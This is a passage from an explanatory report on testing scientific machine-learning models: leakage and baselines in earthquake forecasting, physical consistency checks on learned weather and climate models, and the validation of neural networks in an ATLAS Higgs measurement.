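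Shah found that the test score was higher than the training score, but this doesn't prove that the training and test data overlapped. Overlap should bring the two scores closer together, but it wouldn't normally push the test score above the training score. The test earthquakes may just have been easier to predict, since the network's AUROC was 0.956 for the 1995 Kobe earthquake and only 0.765 for the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan. Mignan told Synced that the network was "significantly overfitting", meaning that it had fitted chance patterns in the training data. However, overfitting usually makes the test score lower than the training score, the opposite of Shah's result.

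Leakage was probably not the main source of the 0.85, because a two-parameter regression, which can't memorize individual cubes, scored just as well. It is still unknown whether leakage added anything to the network's score.

### How leakage inflates a score

Suppose a model has learned nothing about earthquakes and has only memorized its training cubes. The test set has 100 cubes, half of them with aftershocks, and 40 of the 100 were also in the training data. The model gets those 40 right and guesses the other 60, so it gets about 30 of them right. Its score is about 70%, but after a new earthquake it would be right only half the time.

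Duplicates are only one kind of leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, sort the kinds into three broad groups:

- The training and test data are not fully separate.
- The model uses an input that it shouldn't have, such as a flood network that receives the number of emergency calls on the day it is meant to forecast.
- The test data differ from the cases that the scientific claim is about.

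The latest version of Kapoor and Narayanan's count, from May 2024, lists 41 papers from 30 fields that found such errors, affecting 648 papers in all. The count doesn't give an overall error rate, because it includes only fields where someone looked for errors and found them. One review in law found problems in 156 of 171 papers, while one in neuroimaging found them in 18 of 122. Kapoor and Narayanan also stress that an affected paper's claim may still be true.

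Kapoor and Narayanan examined four prominent studies in which complex models seemed to predict civil wars much better than logistic regression. In one study, the researchers had filled in missing values for the training and test data together, so the test data influenced what the model learned. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, none of the complex models was substantially better than logistic regression. *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning*, an earlier version of their work, reports that a lead of 0.14 in AUROC shrank to 0.015.

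Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers alone. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore propose a "model info sheet", in which researchers give a specific argument for why each kind of leakage is absent. Researchers can still make false claims in the sheet, and other people can check it only if they can rerun the analysis. *Science has an AI problem. This group says they can fix it* (Lyon, 2024) describes a broader list of 32 practices recommended by a group of 19 researchers that Narayanan helped lead.

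### What to check before looking for an explanation

A test on unseen data can miss problems even when it is free of leakage. A shortcut that runs through the whole dataset, such as a hospital's markings on its X-rays, helps the model on the test cases too. The test may also assume information that nobody will have in time. DeVries and colleagues gave their network a reconstruction of the fault's slip and counted aftershocks from one second after the mainshock. But Zhu (2026) points out in *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models* that such reconstructions are rarely available in the first hours, when people most need a forecast.

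Comparing a model with a simple baseline is the easiest check, and it would have changed how people read the 2018 result. Mignan and Broccardo reviewed 77 studies that used neural networks to predict earthquakes and found that only 47% compared the network with any baseline, and most of those used another machine-learning method as the baseline. Some of the test sets were also tiny. One widely cited network had a perfect score for earthquakes of magnitude 7 and above, but its test set contained only two.

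The baseline also has to be a good one. For earthquake sequences, that usually means the epidemic-type aftershock sequence model (ETAS), in which every earthquake can trigger others. The expected rate of earthquakes at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ K·e^(α(mᵢ − m₀))·(t − tᵢ + c)^(−p).

Here μ is a constant background rate, and the sum covers all earlier earthquakes of magnitude m₀ or greater. Each one adds an amount that grows with its magnitude mᵢ and shrinks with the time since it happened. K, α, c and p are fitted to past earthquakes. Versions that forecast locations add a term for distance. Anyone can see from the formula why the forecast is high today, although it doesn't explain the mechanics of the faults.

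*Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (Alim, 2026), a preprint that corrects its own earlier version, shows how much a fair baseline can matter. Alim's network had seemed to forecast weekly earthquake counts in Central Asia better than a linear model. Once the linear model could give each area its own average level, the network's remaining gain was 3.4%, which was not statistically significant. That gain came from one week in one area, out of 4,420 cases, and without that case the network was 0.7% worse.

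After comparing the model with a baseline, researchers should check how the data is split into training and test sets. For earthquakes, they should keep whole sequences together so that neighboring mainshocks with shared aftershocks don't end up in different sets.

Testing a model on later events is more reliable, because nobody can have adjusted the model to fit them. Hurricane forecasters get such a test every season, but seismologists may have to wait years for enough large earthquakes. Alim fitted several models to data through 2023 and tested them on earthquakes from 2024 to September 2026. The results again showed that standard forecasts underestimate how often several earthquakes strike one area in the same week. In the original test period, ETAS had forecast 0.72 cases of three or more earthquakes in one area in one week, but there were six. Most of the models with an extra parameter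 for this clustering also did well on the later earthquakes, but one failed because its forecasts were badly wrong outside the period used to fit it. Three predictions that Alim had recorded in advance were also wrong.

These checks should come before any search for an explanation because they take less work and can show that there is nothing special to explain. DeVries and colleagues offered a physical reason for a success that distance from the fault could account for.

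### Forecasting in 2025 and 2026

Neural networks have been much more useful for detecting earthquakes than for forecasting them. According to Zhu, they now find earthquakes in seismic recordings about as reliably as a human analyst, and they pick up many small ones that older methods miss. But networks that forecast earthquakes one event at a time have not yet beaten a well-calibrated ETAS on a shared benchmark published in 2026. Physics-based forecasts seldom beat ETAS either, so knowing more about the mechanism hasn't yet given seismologists better forecasts.

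No agency appears to base its public forecasts on a neural network. The US Geological Survey's aftershock advisories use the Reasenberg-Jones model, a 1989 statistical formula for how the aftershocks of one mainshock decline over time and how large they tend to be. The other operational systems Zhu describes are also statistical. These agencies would lose little at present under Rudin's proposed ban on black boxes, because a readable model does as well as the networks or better.

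That could change. Zhu's own model, QuakeGen, works like an image generator and produces many possible maps of the coming earthquakes. In Zhu's tests, it outperformed the Geological Survey's model on aftershock sequences around the world, partly because its forecasts could follow the shape of a fault, while the older model spreads its forecast evenly in all directions. On daily forecasts for parts of southern California, it only matched ETAS. These results come from a July 2026 preprint by the model's developer, who tested it on earthquakes that had already happened. An agency could run QuakeGen alongside its current model on new earthquakes, as the National Hurricane Center did with DeepMind's model, before deciding whether it needs to know how QuakeGen works.

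## Climate models tested against known physics

Seismologists may wait years for enough large earthquakes to test a model, but climate scientists must wait more than fifty years to check a projection of rainfall in 2080. Governments have to plan sea walls and emissions cuts long before then. Testing a model on past data helps less than usual, because 2080 will probably be warmer than any year on record. Forecasters of extreme weather already face the same problem, because they can't test a model on a storm stronger than any in its training data until one occurs.

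Scientists know a lot about how the atmosphere must behave in any year, such as that air can't appear from nowhere. This lets them run physical consistency checks, like the one with the ruined protein pockets, without waiting for 2080. Most published checks are on learned weather models, the kind the National Hurricane Center now uses. Learned climate models, often called emulators, work in much the same way. They predict the next few hours and use that prediction as the new starting point, but they repeat this for decades instead of days, so a small fault can grow much larger.

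### Air from nowhere

Conservation of mass is easy to check by hand. The pressure at the ground is the weight of the air above it, so a pressure of 1,000 hectopascals (hPa) means that about 10,200 kg of air sits above each square meter. Take a region 1,000 km wide. Suppose that a model's winds, averaged over the whole depth of the atmosphere, enter from the west at 10.0 m/s and leave to the east at 9.9 m/s, with no other flow, rain or evaporation. In six hours, or 21,600 seconds, the winds bring in

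10,200 × (10.0 − 9.9)/1,000,000 × 21,600 ≈ 22 kg

of extra air above each square meter, which should raise the pressure by about 2.2 hPa. If the model's pressure rises by 3 hPa instead, it has created more than 8 kg of air per square meter. That is less than 0.1% of the total and would hardly matter to tomorrow's forecast. But if a climate emulator made the same error everywhere at every step, its atmosphere would more than double in a year.

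In *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models*, Bonavita (2023) applied the same law to Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei. When winds flow together near the ground, the air has to rise, and rising air produces clouds and rain. Pangu-Weather doesn't forecast vertical motion, so Bonavita calculated it from the horizontal winds. Over the sea, the vertical motion was about 40% weaker than in a physics-based forecast with the same grid spacing. The calculation showed no loss of air, but the model's winds converged too weakly, so anyone inferring rain from them would expect too little.

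Bonavita also checked the balance between wind and pressure. Away from the equator, the Earth's rotation turns moving air until it flows nearly along the lines of equal pressure. At 45° latitude, a pressure difference of 10 hPa over 1,000 km corresponds to a wind of about 8 m/s near the ground. Real winds depart slightly from this balance, and the departures are largely what makes air rise. In Pangu-Weather's forecasts, the departures were too small and shrank further as the forecast went on.

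The third fault was blurring. Pangu-Weather's grid points are roughly 28 km apart, but Bonavita found that its forecasts lost realistic variation at scales below about 500 to 700 km. Typhoon Doksuri reached a central pressure of 944 hPa in July 2023. Five and a half days earlier, ECMWF's physics-based model had predicted 957 hPa, while Pangu-Weather had predicted 986 hPa, a much weaker storm. Training a model to minimize its average error produces this kind of blurring, as it did in ECMWF's own learned model.

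Smoothing also reduces the winds' energy. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) compares the winds' total energy during a forecast with its value at the start. The total fell in most of the models trained to minimize squared error and rose in FourCastNet 3, which was trained to forecast a range of outcomes.

Bonavita's results come from one early model, and he averaged the balance figures over only three days. Passing more checks wouldn't settle whether a model is physically consistent either. *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (2026) applies four checks to a regional model and states that together they are not a complete test of physical consistency.

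### Disturbing a calm atmosphere

A model's response to a disturbance can also show how much physics it has learned. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, gave Pangu-Weather an average atmosphere, smoother than any real day in its training data. They subtracted the change the model would have made without a disturbance, so that the atmosphere stayed constant, and then disturbed it in one place. They expected the effects to appear all over the globe at once, since nothing in the training ruled that out.

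The effects spread outward much as theory predicts. In one experiment they created an area of low pressure about 5 km up, with no wind around it. After an hour, air was flowing toward the low at about 5 m/s. After three hours it had reached 10 m/s and had begun to turn clockwise, and after six it was flowing nearly along the lines of equal pressure. That is about how fast the Earth's rotation should turn it at 40° north. On the equator, where the rotation has little effect on the wind, the air turned more slowly.

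In another experiment, they placed a weak low in the tropical Atlantic. It grew into a hurricane only if its pressure was at least about 5 hPa below that of its surroundings, and a strong low died out when they removed all the water vapor. Real hurricanes get their energy from condensing vapor, and Pangu-Weather has no equation for that process.

Pangu-Weather probably did not produce these results by memorizing weather maps. But Hakim and Masanam judged the agreement by its general pattern and did not run the same experiments on a physics-based model. Their findings are therefore compatible with Bonavita's. Pangu-Weather may predict the correct direction of air movement but the wrong strength.

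Tobias Selz and George Craig reported in 2023 that Pangu-Weather doesn't reproduce the butterfly effect. In the real atmosphere, a tiny error in the starting conditions grows very fast, because small motions such as those in a thundercloud soon affect larger ones. The smaller the error, the faster it grows at first, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. In Pangu-Weather, small errors grew slowly, at a rate that didn't depend on their size. If errors of every size doubled each day, for example, each halving of the starting error would add a day of useful forecasts, without limit.

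Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that this fault is closely tied to the model's success. The training data leave out the smallest and fastest motions, so a network can learn their typical effect on large weather systems without acquiring their fast-growing errors. Pangu-Weather consists of four networks, which step forward by 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran only the 1-hour network, the growth of small errors was much closer to that in a physics-based model, but the forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour network.

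Some of that loss may arise simply because the 1-hour network has to run 24 times as often and can add an error each time. But the same pattern appeared in a simplified mathematical atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on complete data reproduced the fast error growth, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of networks trained only on the slow variables at longer intervals. A more physically realistic model therefore does not always forecast better. For larger starting errors, the learned and physics-based models behaved alike, so the missing butterfly effect may matter little in a five-day forecast.

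### Storms stronger than any in training

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, 2025) directly tested whether a model can forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data. They retrained FourCastNet, an earlier and less compute-intensive relative of FourCastNet 3, from scratch on weather data from 1979 to 2015. From one training set they removed every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, which eliminated roughly all category 3 to 5 cyclones and a quarter of the data. For comparison, they removed a random quarter of the data from another set but kept the strong storms. They trained five copies of the model on each set and tested them on 20 category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, defined by pressure below 970 hPa.

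The copies trained on strong storms forecast the new ones fairly well but made them somewhat too weak. The pressures predicted by the other copies barely fell below 980 hPa. When the forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in their training, these copies predicted it would weaken. People relying on such a forecast would have prepared for a moderate storm when a devastating one was coming, and the forecast would have given no sign of the error. Both groups of copies scored about the same on ordinary weather and weak cyclones, so the usual average scores would not have exposed the problem.

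Removing the strong storms of only one ocean from the training data did less harm. Copies trained without strong storms in the western Pacific could still forecast some there, apparently from what they had learned about the Atlantic. Strong winter storms outside the tropics, whose pressure falls just as low, did not help. They get their energy from temperature contrasts rather than condensing water, so they have to be forecast differently.

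Sun and colleagues then ran a physical consistency check on the same forecasts. Around a tropical cyclone, the inward push of the pressure nearly equals the outward effects of the circular motion and the Earth's rotation:

g·∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f·V.

Here Z is the height at which the air has a given pressure, r is the distance from the storm's center, V is the wind speed around the center, g is gravity, and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. The storms in the training data satisfy this equation, but FourCastNet's storms did not satisfy it within about 200 km of the center. The copies that forecast strong storms well satisfied it no better than the copies that failed, so this check would not have helped anyone choose between them.

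More recent results for cyclones are encouraging. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tests three newer models, which forecast a range of outcomes, on 178 tropical cyclones. The two that run operationally outperformed ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than over the whole globe. But their training data included strong storms, so this doesn't show that they could forecast an unprecedented one.

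### The dispute over record heat

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) used real records instead of removing data. It identified every case in 2020 when the temperature or wind at a point on land broke the record since 1979 for that place and month, which gave 162,751 cases of heat, 32,991 of cold and 53,345 of wind. Most of the AI models tested were more accurate than HRES, ECMWF's main physics-based forecast, on all weather together, but HRES was more accurate than every AI model on the records at nearly every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues inferred that the models behave as if their predictions had a soft cap near the most extreme weather in their training data.

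Wessel, Spuler and colleagues replied in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (October 2026) that the comparison was unfair because the AI models forecast the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES forecasts one possible outcome. An average will nearly always fall short on days that turn out to be extreme. Suppose a town's usual summer temperature is 30 °C, and a good model of this kind accounts for 80% of the variation around it. If temperatures follow a bell curve, the model's average forecast will be 38 °C for days that reach 40 °C and 42 °C for days that reach 45 °C. The shortfall grows from 2 degrees to 3 even though the model's forecasts have no cap.

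This explains much of the pattern, but probably not all of it. Zhang and colleagues also ran a comparison using only cases in which both HRES and GraphCast, one of the AI models, forecast a record. Selecting cases by forecast should remove the disadvantage of averaging, but HRES still did better.

Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles instead, so that every model produced a range of outcomes. They tested two learned ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, on heat over land in 2022. They also included ECMWF's ensemble after a standard statistical correction, which is closer to what weather services issue. The first column below shows how often a record was hotter than every run in the ensemble. The second shows the improvement in the Brier score for forecasts made three days ahead. The third shows the number of records that occurred divided by the number the forecasts implied, so 1 is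 ideal.

| Ensemble | Records hotter than every run | Improvement on the uncorrected physics-based ensemble | Records observed per record forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | – | 1.48 |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 14% | 0.72 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% | 0.97 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% | 0.94–0.96 |

The learned ensembles were clearly better here, but the result depends partly on which weather data the forecasts are scored against. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational estimate of each day's weather, which contains 795,818 heat records for 2022. ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather that most AI models learn from, contains 622,799, and only 317,268 are in both. When scored against ERA5, the two learned ensembles lost most of their lead and did worse than the physics-based one on some measures. They did better again when scored against readings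 from 5,778 weather stations, with improvements of 7 to 19% for heat records. Even so, about half of the station records were hotter than every run in the learned ensembles.

The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. AI models that forecast a single average predict record heat poorly, but at least two learned ensembles forecast it better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did in 2022. Nobody has shown the same for record cold or wind.

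These results don't contradict the cyclone experiment either. A temperature that would set a July record in London is ordinary in Baghdad, so a network may have learned about such heat from other places, as FourCastNet learned about Pacific storms from Atlantic ones. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from all regions of the training data, the model failed. A much warmer climate would be closer to that experiment, because some of its weather would have no precedent anywhere in the data.

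### Three ways to build the physics in

Developers can try to prevent physical faults instead of looking for them afterwards. The simplest way is to add a penalty to the training. A network normally adjusts its weights to reduce its forecast error, and developers can have it reduce

forecast error + k × (imbalance)²

instead, where the imbalance might be the 8 kg of air that came from nowhere and k sets how much it counts. If k is small, the network can accept an imbalance in exchange for a slightly better forecast. If k is large, it may satisfy the law at the expense of accuracy. Sun and colleagues think a penalty could teach FourCastNet the balance of winds around a cyclone, but might make other aspects of the storm less realistic. They also doubt that it would help with unprecedented storms, since the well-performing copies lacked the balance too.

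A hard constraint makes a violation impossible. For example, after each step, the program could add up all the air in the model and correct the total. If the average pressure had risen from 985.0 to 985.6 hPa with no change in water vapor, it would subtract 0.6 hPa everywhere. The total would stay exactly right for as long as the model ran, which matters a great deal for a climate emulator. But if the extra air had all appeared in one badly forecast storm, the program would remove most of it from places where the forecast had been correct.

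A hybrid model keeps the traditional equations for large-scale motion and uses a neural network for processes too small for its grid, such as clouds. The best-known hybrid is Google's NeuralGCM. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) reports that NeuralGCM's forecasts were less blurred than those of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, although its grid was coarser. It also reproduced the balance between wind and pressure better than GraphCast. On both tests, ECMWF's physics-based model was closer to the real atmosphere. The equations hold in any climate, but the network learned how clouds behave from today's climate, and NeuralGCM's developers acknowledged in 2024 that the model does not extrapolate to very different ones.

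### A balanced budget and two different futures

Even a model that obeys every conservation law can give a wrong projection. Suppose that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps an extra 4 watts per square meter. The planet warms until it sends the same amount back to space. If each degree of warming sends back λ watts per square meter, the final warming is

ΔT = 4/λ.

A model with λ = 1.6 projects 2.5 °C of warming, and one with λ = 1.0 projects 4 °C. Both would pass a conservation check, because energy in equals energy out in each. The value of λ depends heavily on how clouds change as the world warms, which no conservation law determines.

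Checks against known physics are much better at ruling climate models out than at confirming them. A climate emulator that creates air or loses energy at every step can't correctly predict the climate of 2080, however well it forecasts next week's weather. If an emulator passes, scientists still need evidence that it represents clouds correctly.

### Understanding the parts or explaining the output

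That evidence is easier to get if the model has a part that deals with clouds. The philosopher Ryan O'Loughlin and his co-authors pointed out in 2025 that climate scientists trust physics-based models partly because they can often trace an error to a particular component, such as the one that represents clouds, and then improve it. Post-hoc explanations relate a model's inputs to its outputs but don't identify a component to repair. O'Loughlin and his co-authors would therefore like developers to build learned models from parts that scientists can understand separately.

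This argument is strong for climate in particular, because scientists can test a component long before they can test the projection. For example, they can compare a model's clouds with satellite measurements this year. The argument is incomplete because errors in two components can cancel out today but not in 2080. It is also a reason to prefer hybrids to networks like Pangu-Weather, where nobody knows which weights represent clouds.

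ECMWF has made the case for post-hoc explanation in *Unlocking the black box*, which describes a *Nature Geoscience* paper co-written by Jesper Dramsch, a machine-learning specialist at ECMWF. Dramsch and co-authors argue that explanation methods can expose misleading correlations in the data and show when a model is too sensitive to small changes in an image. They found that few geoscientists use these methods, with 25.5% of research papers mentioning AI and 6.1% mentioning explainable AI. In work on natural hazards, researchers made explanation a priority only when paying users or funders required it.

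Dramsch presents explanation as one of several tools at ECMWF. His colleagues also withhold one type of observation, as if a satellite had failed, and check whether the forecast is still good. This test is probably more useful to a forecaster than a map of influential inputs, because it measures what happens to the forecast when an input is missing.

Explanations may be more useful to researchers who are looking for ideas. In *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*, Mengaldo suggests that scientists compare the data a successful model relies on with what they already believe, and investigate where the two differ. His example is a network that predicts heatwaves in Indochina. If it relies mostly on rising temperatures over the previous two days, meteorologists have learned nothing new, but an unexpected input might lead them to a new hypothesis. He requires the explanation to be accurate,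 reproducible and understandable, and warns that researchers often wrongly assume it is accurate.

Mengaldo also assumes from the start that the model has learned real causal relationships. Someone who needs a projection for 2080 can't assume that, because she most needs to find out whether it is true.

### What climate advice can rest on

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose assessments inform international negotiations, based the projections in its 2021 report mainly on physics-based models. It also used emulators, which were simple physical models with a few equations, adjusted to match the larger models. Its next full assessment is still in preparation, so the panel has not yet assessed the newer emulators built with machine learning.

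The main attraction of learned models is speed. They run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than traditional ones, according to Sun and colleagues, so scientists could simulate thousands of possible versions of the coming decades and count the rare disasters. But if a learned model can't produce a cyclone stronger than those in its training data, running it for longer won't show how often such storms occur. Sun and colleagues put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a model can extrapolate in this way. For weather, Zhang and colleagues recommend that governments keep funding physics-based models and run them alongside the AI ones.

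Using an emulator to estimate results between runs of a physics-based model is easier to defend. Suppose scientists have run the physics-based model for low, medium and high emissions. They can train an emulator on the low and high runs, test it on the medium one, and then use it for other emissions levels in between. An adviser comparing twenty emissions policies could reasonably rely on an emulator that passed this test, without an explanation of its weights. The test would show only that the emulator agrees with the physics-based model, so if that model is wrong about clouds, the emulator will be wrong in the same way.

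## Where physicists require an explanation

Like climate scientists, particle physicists often train networks on simulations, and a faulty simulation can mislead the network. But particle physicists can compare their simulations with huge numbers of real collisions. In *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026) ask at which steps between the detector and the announcement of a discovery physicists can safely use an opaque model. Their review belongs to VERaiPHY, a series that sets standards for testing machine learning in particle physics, astrophysics and cosmology. Their answer depends mostly on what physicists do with the model's output.

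### From the detector to the claim

A Higgs boson decays almost at once, and physicists detect only the particles it leaves behind. Other processes also produce these particles, so to claim a discovery, physicists need an excess of such events that chance would very rarely produce. Grosso and colleagues divide this work into four stages.

The first stage is data collection. At the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, bunches of protons cross 40 million times a second inside a detector called ATLAS, which can store only about 1,000 of these events each second. A system called the trigger chooses them almost instantly, and nobody can recover the rest. The second stage is summarization, in which software turns the detector's raw signals into quantities such as a particle's energy, and then into a few numbers that help separate signal from background. The third stage is statistical modeling. Physicists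 work out how those numbers should be distributed if a given theory is true, usually by simulating both the collisions and the detector. In the last stage, statistical inference, they compare the real data with the model to measure a quantity or to decide whether an excess is too large to be chance.

### Weak models and misleading ones

Grosso and colleagues accept a model that is merely suboptimal. They also accept a biased model if physicists can correct the bias by calibration and measure the error that remains. They never accept a model whose errors the standard checks do not detect.

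Take a tagger, a program used in summarization to pick out events that contain a certain kind of particle. Suppose a year's data contain 100 signal events, and the tagger also lets through 1,600 background events. The background typically fluctuates by √1,600 = 40 events. A tagger that keeps 80% of the signal gives an excess of 80 events, or two of these fluctuations (2σ). One that keeps only 60% gives 60 events, or 1.5σ. With n times as much data, the signal grows by a factor of n but the fluctuation by only √n, so the weaker tagger catches up when

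√n = 80/60, or n ≈ 1.8.

Its users have to collect 1.8 times as much data, but what they eventually claim is just as valid.

This holds only if they know that the tagger keeps 60% of events. If they believe it keeps 80%, they will see 60 events and infer that there were 75, when there were 100. More data would only make them more confident in the wrong number.

Calibration can often correct this kind of mistake. Grosso and colleagues describe it for networks that imitate the detector. A full simulation takes 1 to 10 seconds per collision, so a billion collisions would take one processor at least 32 years. A network can be 1,000 to 100,000 times faster, but it may get the rarest high-energy events wrong. Physicists can measure the error in a control region, a set of real collisions in which they expect almost no signal. If the network predicts 200 high-energy events there and the detector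 recorded 250, they multiply its predictions by 1.25. A prediction of 40 background events in the region where they look for the signal then becomes 50. The correction is uncertain by about 6%, because 250 events fluctuate by about 16, so the corrected prediction is 50 ± 3. The uncertainty of 3 is smaller than the natural fluctuation of 7 in a count of 50, as Grosso and colleagues require. They also require that physicists keep the control data out of training and include the remaining error in the uncertainty of the final result.

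The weak point is the assumption that the network makes the same mistake in both regions. Physicists often derive a correction from fewer quantities than the network uses, so the correction can miss errors that depend on the remaining quantities.

Some errors are much harder to notice. A tagger may learn to rely on a quirk of the simulation, and then do well on simulated test events but fail on real ones. Its efficiency may also depend on how many protons collide at once, in a way that the simulation gets wrong. If physicists then use a biased model to produce training data for another, the second model can make the bias worse. The rule forbids all of this, but nobody can apply it completely, because physicists don't yet know about the errors that the standard checks miss. It is more useful as a guide to where they should look hardest, which is the statistical model, because an uncorrected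 error there directly affects the claim, while a poor choice of summary usually reduces sensitivity.

### Where an explanation is essential

Grosso and colleagues also list the uses for which physicists need to understand how a model decides, or to state its reasons in physical terms:

| Use of the model | Explanation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger and automatic control of experiments | Essential for the overall strategy, not for each decision | Physicists must know what the system tends to discard, and whether it pursues the right goal |
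| Claims based on anomaly detection | Essential | An excess may come from new physics or from a faulty detector |
| Testing whether a theory fits the data | Essential | Physicists need to know which part of the theory or calibration to repair |
| Suggesting new theory | Essential | A pattern that nobody can describe suggests nothing |
| Tagging events after validation | Optional | The analysis needs only the overall rates of correct and false tags |
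| Fast simulation with verified output | Optional | Only the statistical properties of the simulated events matter |
| Exploring data for ideas | Optional | A later, separate test decides whether an idea is right |

Anomaly detection shows most clearly why a good statistical result may not be enough. Suppose a network flags 300 unusual events where physicists expected 200. Chance would almost never produce that excess. But if most of the 300 were recorded in one corner of the detector, the likely cause is a bad cable. If they come from all over the detector and the particles in each event add up to the same mass, the cause may be a new particle. A physicist who has only the network's score can't tell which explanation is right or what experiment to do next.

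The same network needs no explanation when physicists use it only for suggestions about where to look. The danger then is that they test a suggestion on the same data that produced it. If they search 100 independent regions for a fluctuation that has a 1% chance of appearing in each, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one. Grosso and colleagues therefore want physicists to test the suggestion on new data or correct for the size of the search.

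In a review from the same series, Gambhir and colleagues seem to reject the optional half of the list. Asked when physicists need not care about explainability, they answer "never!" and give fast simulation as an example of a use that still requires it. But they count careful validation as part of explaining a model, including tests of how it behaves under different conditions, which this report calls validation and physical consistency checking. Under both reviews, physicists could use an opaque fast simulation after thorough testing, so the disagreement here is mainly about what to call the testing.

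They differ more about what a test can establish. Gambhir and colleagues think nobody can tell whether a network's success will carry over to slightly different data without knowing what assumptions its design and training have built into it. A tagger validated in one energy range might fail at higher energies. This is a good reason to look inside the tagger before using it there, though a new control region at those energies, where one exists, would test it more directly.

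Gambhir and colleagues also report that much of the apparent advantage of better taggers disappears in the final measurement. If so, physicists may often lose little by choosing a simpler tagger. As for learning new theory from a model, Gambhir and colleagues say that explainable AI has "not yet" explained anything novel in particle physics, although it has given cosmologists some new insights.

### A network inside a Higgs measurement

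The ATLAS experiment has used opaque neural networks at the stage where errors do the most damage. In *Measurement of off-shell Higgs boson production in the H∗→ZZ→4ℓ decay channel* (2024), the ATLAS Collaboration studied off-shell Higgs bosons, which have far more energy than the particle's usual mass allows. These events help to measure the Higgs boson's width, which is inversely related to its lifetime. Theory predicts a width of 4.1 MeV, but detectors blur masses by 1,500 MeV or more, so nobody can measure the width directly. The usual rate of Higgs production depends on the strength of the Higgs boson's interactions divided by the width, while the off-shell rate depends on the strength alone. Dividing the off-shell rate by the usual rate therefore gives the width, assuming that no unknown particles affect the two rates differently.

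The measurement is difficult because the signal interferes with a background process that leaves the same four particles, and partly cancels it. If μ is the signal strength, with μ = 1 the standard prediction, the expected number of events is

N = μ·S − √μ·I + B,

where S is the signal, I the interference and B the background. If S were 10 and I were 20, then μ = 0 and μ = 4 would predict the same number of events. Physicists have to tell such cases apart by the energies and angles of the particles. They used to sort the events into a histogram of a single quantity, which loses some of that information.

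ATLAS instead trained networks to distinguish simulated events of one process from those of a reference process, using 14 measured quantities. If the two sets of events are the same size and a perfect network outputs s for an event, that event is s/(1 − s) times as likely under the first process as under the reference. For example, an output of 0.8 means the event is four times as likely under the first process. ATLAS combined the ratios for the different processes to find how likely each event was at any value of μ, then multiplied these likelihoods across all events.

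In a histogram analysis, a badly trained network is like the weak tagger, because physicists get the probabilities by counting how many simulated events fall in each bin. In neural simulation-based inference, they get the probabilities from the score itself, which is why the collaboration's methods paper, *An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS* (2024), calls high-quality estimates "imperative". Suppose the right output for each of ten events is 0.75, a ratio of 3, and the network gives 0.8, a ratio of 4. The combined ratio is then too large by a factor of (4/3)¹⁰, or about 18.

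ATLAS averaged the outputs of 100 to 700 networks for each ratio and never applied a network to events from its own training. Before relying on the result, ATLAS made these checks:

- It compared the networks' ratios with ratios counted directly from large simulated samples, at μ = 0.3 and μ = 1.7.
- It used the networks to reweight events simulated at μ = 1 so that they should look like events at the other two values, and compared the results with real simulations of those values.
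- It trained another network to tell reweighted events from directly simulated ones, and that network could not.
- It ran the full analysis on simulated data with known values of μ and recovered them over a wide range. It also recovered them when a different program had simulated the main background.
- It compared the networks' scores for the real collisions with the predictions, and found good agreement.

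The analysis also had 127 adjustable quantities for possible errors in the detector and the theory, and the fit did not move any of them significantly from its independently estimated value. ATLAS used real events in a control region to set the size of the main background. It calculated the final margins of error by simulating the whole experiment many times, because the usual formula fails when there is interference.

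The result was μ = 0.87, with a range of 0.33 to 1.62 and a significance of 2.5σ against the hypothesis of no off-shell Higgs bosons. The earlier histogram analysis of the same collisions had reached 0.8σ. Part of that gain was luck, since a result at least this strong had only an 11% chance if the standard prediction is right. The expected significance, a fairer comparison, rose from 0.5σ to 1.3σ. By the square-root rule for the tagger, the old method would have needed roughly seven times as much data to reach the same expected significance. After adding a second type of decay, ATLAS reached 3.7σ, short of the 5σ that particle physicists normally require for a discovery. It estimated the Higgs boson's width at 4.3 MeV.

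None of the checks shows how the networks combine the 14 quantities. ATLAS also found it difficult to identify which kind of event had made the result stronger than expected. These gaps seem acceptable here, because the Standard Model, the established theory of particles, already explains off-shell Higgs bosons and the networks only helped to measure how many there were. Physicists would have no such theory to account for an unexplained excess from an anomaly detector.

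The checks still depend heavily on simulation. Grosso and colleagues warn that a model can give the same answer with two simulation programs and still be wrong, because nature may differ from both. ATLAS's alternative program calculated the underlying collision to the same level of approximation as the first, so comparing the two would probably not reveal an error caused by that approximation.

### Pictures of black holes

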